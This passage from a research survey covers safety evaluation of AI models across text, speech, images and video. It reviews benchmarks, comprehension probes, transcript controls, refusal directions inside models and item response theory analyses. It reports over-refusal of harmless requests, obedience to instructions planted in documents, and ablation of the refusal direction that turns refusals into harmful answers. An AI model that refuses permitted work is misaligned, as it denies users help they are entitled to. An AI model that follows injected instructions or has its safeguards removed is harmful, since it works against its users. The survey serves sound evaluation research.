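The first column is a high standard because it takes the best of three models, so comparing Gemini-3-Pro with itself is fairer. In that comparison, writing out the cue still more than doubled its safe responses to a child's voice. For anger, however, Gemini-3-Pro responded as expected only 32% of the time even with the cue in writing, so recognizing anger in speech more accurately would not solve most of the problem. The model may not treat an angry voice as a reason to change its answer.

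Other models show an even larger gap between identifying a vocal cue and acting on it. Qwen3-Omni identified a child's voice 90.0% of the time but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. GPT-4o-Audio identified slurred speech 92.8% of the time and acted on it in 2.7% of its answers.

The identification scores are hard to interpret because these questions used only recordings that contained the cue. Kimi-Audio scored 1.3% on the choice between child and adult, where guessing would give 50%, so it must have answered "adult" almost every time. A model that almost always answered "child" would score close to 100% without listening. Adding recordings of adults would prevent this. *VoxSafeBench* did include matched harmless clips in a separate task on unsafe background sounds, where seven models correctly judged 46.9% of the unsafe clips and 90.8% of the harmless ones.

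A model can score low for safe responses without giving risky answers, because a reply earns credit only if it mentions the cue. Kimi-Audio directly answered 17.5% of the requests spoken in an angry voice and earned credit for 1.3%. Its other replies were mostly broken, irrelevant or too general to count. However, all the models had a written reminder that voices and background sounds might matter, so they might do worse in ordinary use.

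The synthetic voices do not seem to have caused the failures. Three adults recorded the same scripts for anger, a child in the background, unsafe background content and conversations that others could overhear. Average scores changed by at most 3.2 points, and the models kept nearly the same ranking. The adults did not record the scripts for children's voices or slurred speech, so the results for those cues depend on synthetic recordings.

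### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Background sound can also make a request safer. "What's the fastest way to kill them all?" is alarming on its own but not over the noise of a video game. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined 500 harmful-sounding spoken requests with backgrounds such as games, kitchens and sports, then varied the voices to make 3,000 recordings. In a sample of 50, human raters judged 92.0% of the requests harmful on their own and 95.3% harmless with the background.

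The 12 models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings. Yang and colleagues also publish a score that combines this over-refusal rate with the refusal rate for the same speech without a background, so the second rate can be calculated from the score.

| Model | Speech alone (harmful) | With background (harmless) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4% | 17.8% | −65.6 points |
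| Kimi-Audio | 90.4% | 30.0% | −60.4 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 82.6% | 66.2% | −16.4 points |
| GPT-Audio | 41.6% | 42.8% | +1.2 points |

GPT-Audio refused about as often with the background as without it. Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio appear to use the background best, but the noise may just have made the harmful words harder for them to recognize, even though the human raters found the speech easy to understand. There is some reason to suspect this of Kimi-Audio, which identified unsafe background sounds only 31% of the time in *VoxSafeBench*.

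When Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background to the same recordings, the average refusal rate fell for every model. A written cue made models more cautious in *VoxSafeBench* and less cautious here, which suggests that models make more use of context in words than in sound. Alternatively, any reassuring note may lower refusals. Researchers could test this by attaching descriptions of the background to requests that really are harmful.

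Changing the voice had no consistent effect on over-refusal. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of harmless requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one, but in other models the effect was different or almost absent.

### Which speech comparisons are like with like

The closest comparison between text and speech pairs a typed request with a neutral reading of the whole request, as in Tier 1 of *VoxSafeBench* and the safety tests by Aloufi and colleagues. Even these pairs can't show a gap in behaviour without a check that the model understood the request. Recordings of the same words in two voices match just as closely, but they measure the effect of the voice, not the effect of moving from text to speech.

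A written cue such as "The speaker is a child" gives the model a fact and also a hint that the fact matters, which a child's voice does not give. The difference in results between the two cues shows how well the model uses what it hears, but does not measure the effect of converting a request to speech. Speech with a revealing background sound and the same speech without it are not a matched pair, because the sound changes the right answer.

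The spoken and typed items in *RedVox* also don't match exactly. Participants read a harmful statement aloud and typed a short follow-up question, whereas the text version put both in one message. Harmful or borderline replies were most common with speech, at 10% to 44% depending on the model, but some of the increase could come from splitting the request. Savoldi and colleagues chose this design because models understand instructions less well when they come only as speech.

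*RedVox* also compares fully typed requests with and without a silent or noisy recording attached, keeping the words the same. Adding the recording made most of the open models give more harmful or borderline replies, by up to 20 points for Voxtral, a model from the French company Mistral. In earlier experiments, by contrast, adding blank pictures made some models more cautious.

A typed request with a silent recording attached would therefore be a better baseline for a spoken request than typed text alone. *VoxSafeBench* includes fully spoken requests and *RedVox* includes silent recordings, but neither includes both.

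## Experiments that separate reading a request from refusing it

When a model gives a harmless reply to a pictured or spoken request, it may have refused the request or may not have understood it. Researchers try to tell the two apart by asking the model what the input contains, by giving the request as text instead of a picture, or by examining the activity inside the model as it produces its reply.

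### Scoring both formats on the same requests

Comprehension checks like those in *Omni-SafetyBench* let researchers calculate safety rates using only the requests a model understood. This removes replies that are safe only because the model misunderstood the request, but it also introduces a selection effect, since the requests a model can read in a picture are not a random sample of the benchmark.

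In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests, the model gave 10 harmful answers to the typed versions and 20 to the 70 image versions it understood. Suppose the researcher now checks the model's answers to the typed versions of those 70 requests and finds that 9 were harmful.

| Requests | Number | Harmful answers to text | Harmful answers to images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood as images | 70 | 9 (12.9%) | 20 (28.6%) |
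| Misread as images | 30 | 1 (3.3%) | No usable result |
| All | 100 | 10 (10%) | No usable rate |

The 18.6-point gap between 28.6% and 10% compares 70 image requests with 100 typed ones. On the same 70 requests, the gap is 15.7 points. The other 2.9 points arose because the model nearly always refused the typed versions of the requests it misread in images. Comparing different sets of requests can also understate the gap. If five of the ten harmful typed answers had been to requests the model misread in images, the rate for text on the remaining 70 would be 7.1% and the gap on those 70 would be 21.4 points.

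Even the like-for-like gap describes only those 70 requests. Because the other 30 were misread, the gap for the whole benchmark could still be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Statisticians would call understanding a post-treatment variable, because converting a request to an image affects whether the model understands it. Scoring each model on the requests it understood in effect gives each one a different test, so a ranking of models should use only the requests that all of them understood in both formats.

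This kind of selection can remove whole categories of harm. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when studying languages rather than modalities. They made nine versions of each harmful request by writing parts of it in English, Chinese or Spanish, and analysed a request only if all nine passed automatic checks. Of 300 requests, 190 remained. The checks removed all 45 copyright requests and 17 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm.

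Many of these losses had little to do with bad translations. The model that checked whether each version kept its meaning rejected 24 unaltered English copyright requests. For 14 of the chemical and biological requests, it returned 105 empty replies, perhaps because it declined to judge them. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, keeping only complete sets preserves the pairing but changes which requests the results describe.

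### When a probe misleads

A model may refuse the probe itself, because, as *DUAL-Bench* notes, companies tend to set strict limits on copying harmful text out of a picture. A researcher who counts refused probes as misreadings removes the most cautious replies from the results. Suppose that in the example the model also declined to describe ten of the 50 pictures whose requests it refused. The researcher would count 60 understood requests instead of 70, and the attack success rate would rise from 28.6% to 33.3% even though the model behaved no less safely.

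Refusals may have lowered a reading score in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They asked six models to copy out the text in pictures of moral dilemmas and counted refusals as failures. GPT-4o-mini's transcripts matched the original at 99% and 95% on two sets of pictures, but at only 67% on a third. The third set varied the race, gender and profession of the people in one dilemma, which could easily make a cautious model decline. Illegible text is a less likely explanation, because the same software produced all three sets.

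Strict marking causes a similar error. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in code, a rule requiring an exact match marked nearly word-perfect readings as failures. The study also shows why a probe cannot replace harmless requests in the same format. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful coded requests, which was equally consistent with recognising the harm and with refusing anything in code.

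A probe can also be easier than the task it stands for. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) gave models pictures of short, harmless passages and asked questions about them. Shi counted a model as having "recognised" the evidence if the correct answer appeared in the model's own transcript of the picture. With letters about 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the evidence for 84% of the questions. It answered 70.8% of those questions correctly from the original text, 66.4% from its own transcript and only 55.7% from the picture.

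The difference between transcript and picture is 10.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 16.6. Most of the wrong answers were other names or facts from the same passage, so misspelled words were not the main cause. Enlarging the letters to 24 pixels cut the difference to 3.8 points. If a researcher chose the smallest type that passed a transcription check, the model would therefore be able to copy the text but not fully use it.

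Models that write out their reasoning before they answer had little or no such difference (3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and none for Gemini 4), apparently because they first quote the passage in their reasoning. A transcription probe is therefore better evidence for these models than for models that answer at once. For models that answer at once, a closer probe would be a harmless request in the same form as the harmful one. For example, an image that asks how to copy a banknote could be changed to ask how to copy a party invitation. A useful answer would show that the model can act on a request in that format.

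Probes can still separate misreading from failure to refuse when harmful answers greatly outnumber misreadings. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept video. When a harmful video came with a harmless-sounding question on the same topic, 48.3% of the replies were harmful. On a separate prompt, the models labelled four attributes of the videos with 91.4% average accuracy. Even if every mistake fell on a different video, at most about 34% of the videos would have a wrong label. If that accuracy applies to the tested videos, at least 14 of the 48.3 percentage points must come from videos for which the models labelled all four attributes correctly. Correct labels show that a model recognised what was happening, but not that it connected the scene with the question.

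### Replacing the picture with its words

A replacement control gives the model the same content in text form. If a machine transcript of an image gets the same result as the original typed request, but the image itself gets a different one, the words alone cannot explain the difference. For a scene, a caption replaces the transcript.

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of text with images of the same text, measures accuracy rather than refusals. It tested over 30 models on 1,500 questions about perception, reasoning and general knowledge, presenting each question once as text and once as an image of that text. Nearly all the models did worse with the images. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 11.7 for GPT-5.2 and 31.0 for NEO-9B-SFT, an open model. Because the models had nothing to refuse, these drops suggest how much harder a harmful request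 might be to read as an image, apart from any effect of a model's caution.

For two models, the researchers also ran the pictures through text-recognition programs and typed in the results.

| What the model received | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| Best machine transcript | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Picture of the text | 52.3% | 50.2% |
| Worst machine transcript | 33.2% | 35.4% |

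The best transcript closed 54% of the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B and 74% for InternVL3.5-8B. The worst transcript gave far worse results than the picture, so the usefulness of a transcript control depends on the quality of the transcription program.

The models received typed words in that condition, so the remaining 2 to 3 points must come from errors in the transcript, lost layout such as the structure of a formula, or chance. With 1,500 questions, a 3-point difference between two independent scores would be less than two standard errors, although pairing the answers would make the comparison more precise. *VISTA-Bench* instead treats the remaining points as a sign that models reason differently over pictured and typed words.

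Making the text in a picture easier to read can help as much as transcribing it. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 9.2 points when the questions appeared in a handwriting typeface and 7.7 when they appeared in very small type, but almost nothing with large letters or a standard typeface. In a few settings it did slightly better with pictures than with text. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, however, remained less accurate with pictures than with text at every type size in the preliminary tests.

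When a safety test compares a request shown in a picture with its transcript, the transcript should have a blank picture attached. Otherwise, replacing the picture with text also removes the effect of having a picture attached. That effect differs between models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a blank picture or an unrelated line drawing made several models more cautious, but a blank picture raised the attack success rate against Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%.

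### Moral dilemmas as text, captions and images

Yang and colleagues used both a transcript and a caption. Their software generated more than 84,000 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one group of people to save another, and drew each as a scene in the style of a video game with the written dilemma in the picture. Each model answered yes or no in three conditions:

- from the typed dilemma
- from its own caption of the scene and its own transcript of the words
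- from the picture

They call the difference between the typed dilemma and the caption a context gap, because the caption adds detail. They call the difference between the caption and the picture a modality gap.

For most models, switching from captions to pictures changed the responses more than switching from typed dilemmas to captions. As the number of lives saved per life lost rose from one-tenth to ten, Llama-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 with typed dilemmas and followed a similar curve with captions. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted about 10% of the time with text and almost always with pictures. The researchers also estimated how much a benefit to the decision-maker changed LLaVA's log odds of acting. The effect was −0.17 with text, −0.05 with captions and +0.46 with pictures, an increase of 0.12 from text to captions and 0.51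 from captions to pictures. Gemini-2.5-Flash was much more consistent across the three conditions.

Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures trigger a fast, intuitive kind of judgement that bypasses safety training, but their design does not rule out a simpler explanation. The picture condition both turns the words into pixels and adds a scene, so either change could be responsible. One would also expect a flat response curve from a model that can copy out the numbers but does not use them, as in Shi's experiments. Adding a condition with the words on a plain background would help to separate these effects.

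The differences in refusal rates are smaller than the conclusion suggests. On one set of dilemmas, Gemini-2.5-Flash refused 0.55% with text, 0.91% with captions and 0.06% with pictures. The relative fall with pictures is large, but the model answered at least 98.9% of the dilemmas in every condition, and the researchers had turned down its adjustable safety filters. The caption prompt also asked for "related moral conflict", which may have drawn attention to the features that cause refusals.

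A model's choice in a trolley problem and its tendency to refuse harmful requests are different constructs, but the three-way design can also be applied to refusals. The results suggest that the model's own caption is a demanding control, because it contains only what the model recognized in the image.

### Instructions inside documents

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) used a transcript control to test whether models follow instructions that someone other than the user has placed in a document. The models had to answer questions about each document, and the safe response was to ignore the instruction. With 89 documents, Qwen3-VL-8B carried out the instruction in 70.96% of cases when the document was text, 41.80% when it was a machine transcript of the page images, and 1.11% when it was the page images themselves.

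The rate falls by about 70 points from text to images. The transcript accounts for 29 of those points, and the other 41 appear only when the model has to work from the page image. Recognition errors in the instruction itself seem to matter little, because correcting them in the transcript raised the rate by only 3.3 points, which could be chance. Most of the fall therefore comes from something other than words a machine could not read.

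Liu and colleagues also limited the comparison to documents that the model had understood in both formats, which avoids the selection error in the 100-request example. Qwen3-VL-8B answered the questions about 46 documents perfectly from both text and images. On those documents, it carried out one kind of instruction in 72.4% of text cases and 3.4% of image cases. A correct answer shows that the model read the relevant fact on the page, but it may not have read the instruction.

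A stronger test kept the page the same and changed only whether the user permitted the instructions in it. When the user prohibited them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed few of the instructions in images. When the user permitted them, it followed all of them in both text and images, so it must have been able to read the ones it had not followed. GPT-5-nano followed far fewer instructions from images than from text even with permission, so poor reading may explain more of its result.

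Direct probes were less reliable here. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy out an instruction of another kind without obeying it. When given the document as text, the model obeyed the instruction in 89 of 90 cases. These counted as failures to report the words, but the model had to read the instruction to obey it, so a low score on this probe did not mean that the model had failed to read the words.

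The figure of 1.11% does not mean that page images are generally safe, because the same model's rate for that other kind of instruction was 78.0% with images, compared with 98.7% with text. The result also concerns instructions from a third party, not harmful requests from a user. A model that tends to treat words in a picture as something to look at rather than act on would do well on this test. That tendency might explain some of the lower attack success rates for pictured instructions in *UniSAFE*, but it would make the model less useful to people who photograph a question to get an answer.

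### A refusal direction inside the model

Probes and replacement controls infer what happened from the model's replies. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for the decision itself. A language model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Researchers average the activations at one layer for requests that the model refuses, do the same for requests that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a refusal direction:

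r = (average for refused requests − average for answered requests) / length of that difference

The refusal score of a new input with activations h is the dot product h · r. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but suppose each input had only two, with averages of (5, 2) for refused requests and (1, 2) for answered ones. The direction r would be (1, 0), and an input with activations (4, 7) would score 4.

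A high score shows only that an input resembles the refused requests. To test whether the direction affects the model's replies, researchers remove it from the activations or strengthen it.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, separated reading a request from refusing it in five models that accept speech. Each model attaches a speech component to a text model that already had safety training, so its refusals could depend on either part. The test set had 588 harmful spoken requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a question about how experts contain malicious software. One synthetic voice read all of them.

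The researchers measured how much each model favoured starting its reply with a refusal ("I'm sorry") over an agreement ("Sure"), on a logarithmic scale. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at the 16th of the text model's 28 layers lowered this margin from 6.85 to −0.25. At the average margin, refusal openings went from about 940 times as likely as agreeing ones to slightly less likely. Removing a direction where the speech component joins the text model changed the margin by only −0.013. Switching off all of the speech component's output lowered it by 4.7, so the model was using the sound.

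The direction also carried over between formats. One calculated from typed requests alone had 99% of the effect of the speech-based direction when Foo and Lee removed it while the model listened. In reverse, the speech-based direction had 73% of the effect of the text-based one. This is some of the best evidence that typed and spoken requests reach a common mechanism, but it has several limits:

- The harmless requests followed templates and the harmful ones did not. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79.
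- A shift in the first word did not always change the reply. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA's.
- All the recordings were word-for-word readings, and a model may convert such speech into something like an internal transcript.

Because of the third limit, the result applies best to requests whose harm is in the words. *VoxSafeBench* found that models often recognise a child's voice without taking it into account. Finding a direction in spoken sentences about malware does not show whether a speaker's voice can trigger that direction.

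Foo and Lee also found that the problem with comprehension probes has a counterpart inside the model. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a simple score separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction at that layer changed the margin by only −0.10. A model can therefore contain information about harm at a layer where its decision does not depend much on that information.

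### Carrying a text direction over to images and video

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction calculated only from text works for pictures. They showed models safe and unsafe photographs and asked for captions. At first the direction separated the two poorly. In Gemma 3, both kinds of photograph scored high on it, as though any picture were a reason to refuse.

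In the two-number example, this would happen if attaching a picture added 4 to the first activation. A harmless photograph would then score 5, the same as the average refused text. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shared component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, then subtracted it. This moved unsafe photographs towards the refused texts and safe ones towards the answered texts.

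They then strengthened the direction for inputs that scored as unsafe after the correction.

| Model | Refuses unsafe photographs, before | After | Refuses safe photographs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe photographs and 97.1% of unsafe ones. With it, the models could mostly tell the two apart, so they must have picked up enough from the unsafe photographs to treat them differently. Their low refusal rates beforehand were therefore not simply a failure to recognize what the photographs showed. It is less clear whether they should have refused, since describing an unpleasant photograph can be reasonable.

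The coloured images serve much the same purpose as anchor items. Subtracting their average assumes that a plain coloured square and a detailed photograph produce the same picture-related component in the model's activations. If photographs produce a larger one, the corrected scores will still be too high. D'Incà and colleagues describe the subtraction as an approximation that may not always hold.

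The same shift complicates comparisons of refusal scores between text and video. In all six models in *V-DEAL*, the refusal score was lower for a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question than for a harmful typed question. *V-DEAL* takes this as evidence that understanding visual content triggers refusal less strongly than understanding text. But it compared raw scores, and adding a video may raise or lower them regardless of what the video shows. Comparing harmful and harmless videos paired with the same question would avoid this problem, but none of the study's four conditions used a harmless video.

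A comparison within video is more reliable. With the same harmful videos, the score was higher in all six models when the typed question was openly harmful than when it was not, and the average refusal rate was 53% rather than 14%. Instructing the models to base their decision on what the video showed cut harmful answers from 48.3% to 0.8%. This suggests that the models could act on the harm in the videos when told to, although the rate would also fall if they had started refusing every video.

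Directions from text can also strengthen a model's tendency to refuse mixed inputs. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) took directions from harmful texts that two open models refused and added them to risky combinations of image and text that the models had failed to refuse. The tendency to refuse rose, and at some layers the increase was larger for risky inputs than for harmless ones.

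Models can also refuse for reasons other than harm. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) calculated a direction from harmless questions that a picture did not contain enough information to answer. A model may decline these because it cannot tell what the answer is. If a researcher builds a refusal direction from replies to blurred pictures of harmful requests, it may mix this reason with objections to harm, and the researcher could not tell from a high score which one applied. Even for text, a single direction may not be enough. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites studies that found several independent safety directions, and one that found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

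### What a shared mechanism says about a shared construct

If later work confirms that one internal mechanism produces refusals of typed, spoken and pictured requests, that would support the idea of a single safety tendency rather than separate habits for each format. It would also fit Borsboom's causal definition of validity, because the mechanism would be a plausible common cause of the benchmark scores.

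Scores from different formats could still be impossible to compare, even if the formats share a refusal mechanism. A pictured request may need to be more obviously harmful than a typed one to trigger that mechanism, in which case the model would refuse pictured requests less often at the same level of harm. In terms of measurement invariance, a shared mechanism supports the claim that the same trait is at work in both formats, but comparing average refusal rates also requires equal loadings and intercepts.

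Typed words and words in an image can take different routes through the same model. Liu and colleagues showed this directly by blocking Qwen3-VL-8B's access to the part of its input that contained an embedded instruction. For one kind of instruction, the share that the model carried out exactly fell from 91% to 0% for text, but only from 53% to 47% for images, because the vision component had already spread the instruction's content across the rest of the page. Two such routes could lead to the same refusal mechanism but send it signals of different strength.

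The lower sensitivity could be a behavioural gap, or it could be a measurement artifact if the picture is blurred or leaves out the harmful detail. The internal score is low in both cases, so researchers still need to check the picture and what the model understood.

A latent trait in item response theory describes differences between models, and studying a mechanism inside one model also reveals little about those differences. Two models could each use one refusal mechanism for all formats and still rank differently in text and images because one has a better vision component. Even models with entirely separate mechanisms could rank the same way in both formats if developers who train carefully on text also train carefully on images. Determining which pattern holds requires results from many models on the same requests, but most of the internal studies cover between two and six models.

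## Statistical models of item-by-item results

Researchers have analysed item-by-item results from many models on text benchmarks and translated benchmarks. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted an invariance or differential item functioning (DIF) model to results from one safety benchmark in several modalities.

The text results still matter when a benchmark is converted to images or speech. If the text version already measures several traits at once, a difference in scores between formats may reflect a change in only one of them.

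### Several traits behind the HarmBench score

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, publishes each model's result on every item of its safety tests. In October 2026 Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models to audit the four HELM datasets that seem to measure refusal of harmful requests. Three were saturated, with models passing 92% to 94% of the items on average. The pass rate on HarmBench was 67%, so it was the only dataset with enough variation to analyse.

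A saturated typed test is also a poor baseline for its converted version. If every model refuses a typed request, the request's difficulty could be anywhere below the range of the models tested, so researchers cannot tell how much converting it to a picture changes that difficulty. Item response theory helps only a little. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model to results from the Anthropic Red Team dataset, on which 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95%. The fit spread those 67 over almost five units of θ, but on a test of 1,000 items the difference between 95.7% and 99.9% is only 42 answers.

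Stewart and colleagues kept 398 of HarmBench's 400 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests inside a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text. An answer passed only if both of HELM's model graders gave it full marks. The researchers fitted each statistical model to 80% of the answers, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits.

The predictions were scored by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. Lower scores are better. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

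| Statistical model | Log-loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits with no assigned meaning | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits, one per item type | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one per subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-trait model beat the best one-trait model in all five splits. The seven-trait model predicted about as well as the three-trait model but needed many more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues preferred three traits. They claim that one trait is too few, but not that three is the true number.

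One result suggests that the fitting did not always work. The ordinary two-parameter model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.470, far worse than the 0.330 of a simpler version in which all items discriminate equally. It also fitted the training answers worse, which should not happen, because the simpler version is a special case of it. The main conclusion doesn't depend on that fit, because among versions with equal discriminations, three traits gave a lower log-loss than one (0.263 versus 0.330).

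Most of the separation between the traits comes from copyright. The traits for direct requests and scenarios correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, and much less on whether it classifies the request as harmful.

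Converting the benchmark to images might change results on the copyright items less than on the others, because a model that never memorised a song's lyrics cannot reproduce them from either a text prompt or a photograph. If images lowered the pass rate by 20 points for direct requests and scenarios but did not change it for copyright items, the overall score would fall by 15 points, although neither group's pass rate changed by that amount.

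The evidence for separating scenarios from direct requests is weaker. Without the copyright items, a two-trait model still predicted better than a one-trait model in every split, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. The one-trait model was also a two-parameter model, a type that had fitted the full benchmark badly. Stewart and colleagues say that the result does not establish two distinct constructs.

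### Developer differences that depend on the matching

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. When they matched the models on a single refusal score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they matched the models separately for each item type, only 1 item remained flagged. A logistic-regression test flagged 17 items with the first matching method and 2 with the second.

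These counts use a strict threshold, set so that only 5% of 5,000 simulated sets of results without any DIF would contain even one false flag. With a separate 5% threshold for each item, the single score produced 94 flags and matching by item type produced 50, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Matching by type therefore reduced the developer differences without clearly removing them. However, models from one developer resemble each other, which can also produce extra flags.

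The fall from 13 flags to 1 has two possible explanations. The single score may have created false differences by mixing item types, as Meredith's analysis predicts. But Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate scores, which come from the same items as the test, can hide real differences between developers. If Anthropic's models were more cautious than OpenAI's in long scenarios, a score for scenarios would include that difference, and matching on that score would hide it.

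An evaluator who compares text and images can avoid this problem by matching on scores from the typed version, because a change that occurs only with pictures cannot affect those scores.

The audit also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. The closed models passed 77.6% of the items and the open ones 50.7%, but the strict test flagged no items. A large gap in overall pass rates (impact) can therefore occur without clear signs of differential item functioning (DIF).

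### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for shared traits across eight text benchmarks. They collected answers from up to 192 models to 5,255 items and estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis to examine how many underlying factors would account for the correlations between these estimates. This analysis covers only the 134 models that had a valid score on every item.

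One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound harmful. Its estimates correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with those from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging these benchmarks into an overall safety score partly cancels out such differences in refusal. If attaching a picture made a model refuse more requests of both kinds, its HarmBench score would rise, its OR-Bench-Hard score would fall, and the average might barely move.

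The third factor is less certain than the first two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three traits, and they treat the existence of at least two as the robust finding. There is also reason to doubt the name "contextual harm". The factor groups AdvBench with Health-ORSC, but AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, which one would expect to go with HarmBench. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by searching replies for set phrases, so the grading method may account for part of the factor. Similarly, a study that graded typed and spoken answers differently could find separate text and speech traits in models that have only one trait.

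The study used 296 HarmBench items, apparently without the copyright requests, which were the clearest exception to a single trait in the audit. Giving HarmBench a single θ may therefore conflict less with the audit than it seems to.

A benchmark's harmless items may measure something different from its harmful ones. The research institute Ai2 reports this for WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, using an item-response method called BenchMIRT. Results on the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety, and results on the harmless ones with general reasoning. If the same holds for images, a drop in scores on the harmless items could reflect weaker reasoning about images instead of over-refusal, and an evaluator would need to read the replies to tell which.

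### Test items that change when translated

Translation is like a change of modality in that each item is converted but the question is meant to stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, November 2026) tested how well items carry over between languages. It used MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a version of the knowledge test Global MMLU with 400 questions in seven languages. About 100 models took each test.

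The researchers estimated every item's difficulty separately in each language. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They used these anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested whether the remaining items were still easier or harder than in English.

On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items tested and 31.8% of the MMLU items showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). The share varied by language, from 34% to 63% on MGSM and from 21% to 69% on MMLU, with Swahili highest or tied for highest on both. The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. For an item that a model would otherwise get right half the time, the average shift across both tests changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, or 38 points when only items with significant DIF are counted.

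These percentages count only items that moved relative to the anchors, so they leave out any shift that translation caused equally in all items. With their method, Dhar and colleagues attribute such a shift to the models' weaker command of the language. This is often reasonable for a mathematics test but, as noted earlier, not for a converted safety benchmark.

Discrimination varied across languages even more than difficulty. MGSM scored 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale where 1 means all languages rank the items identically. Comparing even the spacing between models requires metric invariance, which means that each item's discrimination is equal across languages. Dhar and colleagues could not find a set of items with stable enough discrimination to use as anchors, so they tested only difficulty.

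### A safety benchmark in ten languages

The closest precedent for a safety test across modalities is Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They used MultiJail, which contains 315 mostly harmful requests in ten languages, and sent each version ten times to 61 model configurations. This produced about 1.9 million answers. Their statistical model has a term for each change that could lower the chance of a safe answer in a new language:

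- the model becomes less cautious in that language
- the language makes all requests harder to handle safely
- one particular request becomes harder in that language

If the change affects all models, the first two terms cannot be separated using the answers alone, because of the shifting constant described earlier. The split between them therefore depends on the statistical assumptions that Zhang and colleagues added. Shifts in particular requests are better supported, though they also depend on the anchors and on using English as the reference. When the researchers used other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest shifts shared about 55 entries on average.

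The shifts helped find faulty items. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible. A check of the badly translated requests among the 50 largest shifts found six severe mistranslations. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the shifts, so a conversion with a good average rating may still have changed how difficult its items are.

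Earlier work had found models less safe in languages with little training data, but 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's model family. Misunderstanding explains little of this. In a check of Grok's answers in four languages, 2.2% showed a failure to understand the request, and removing them changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point.

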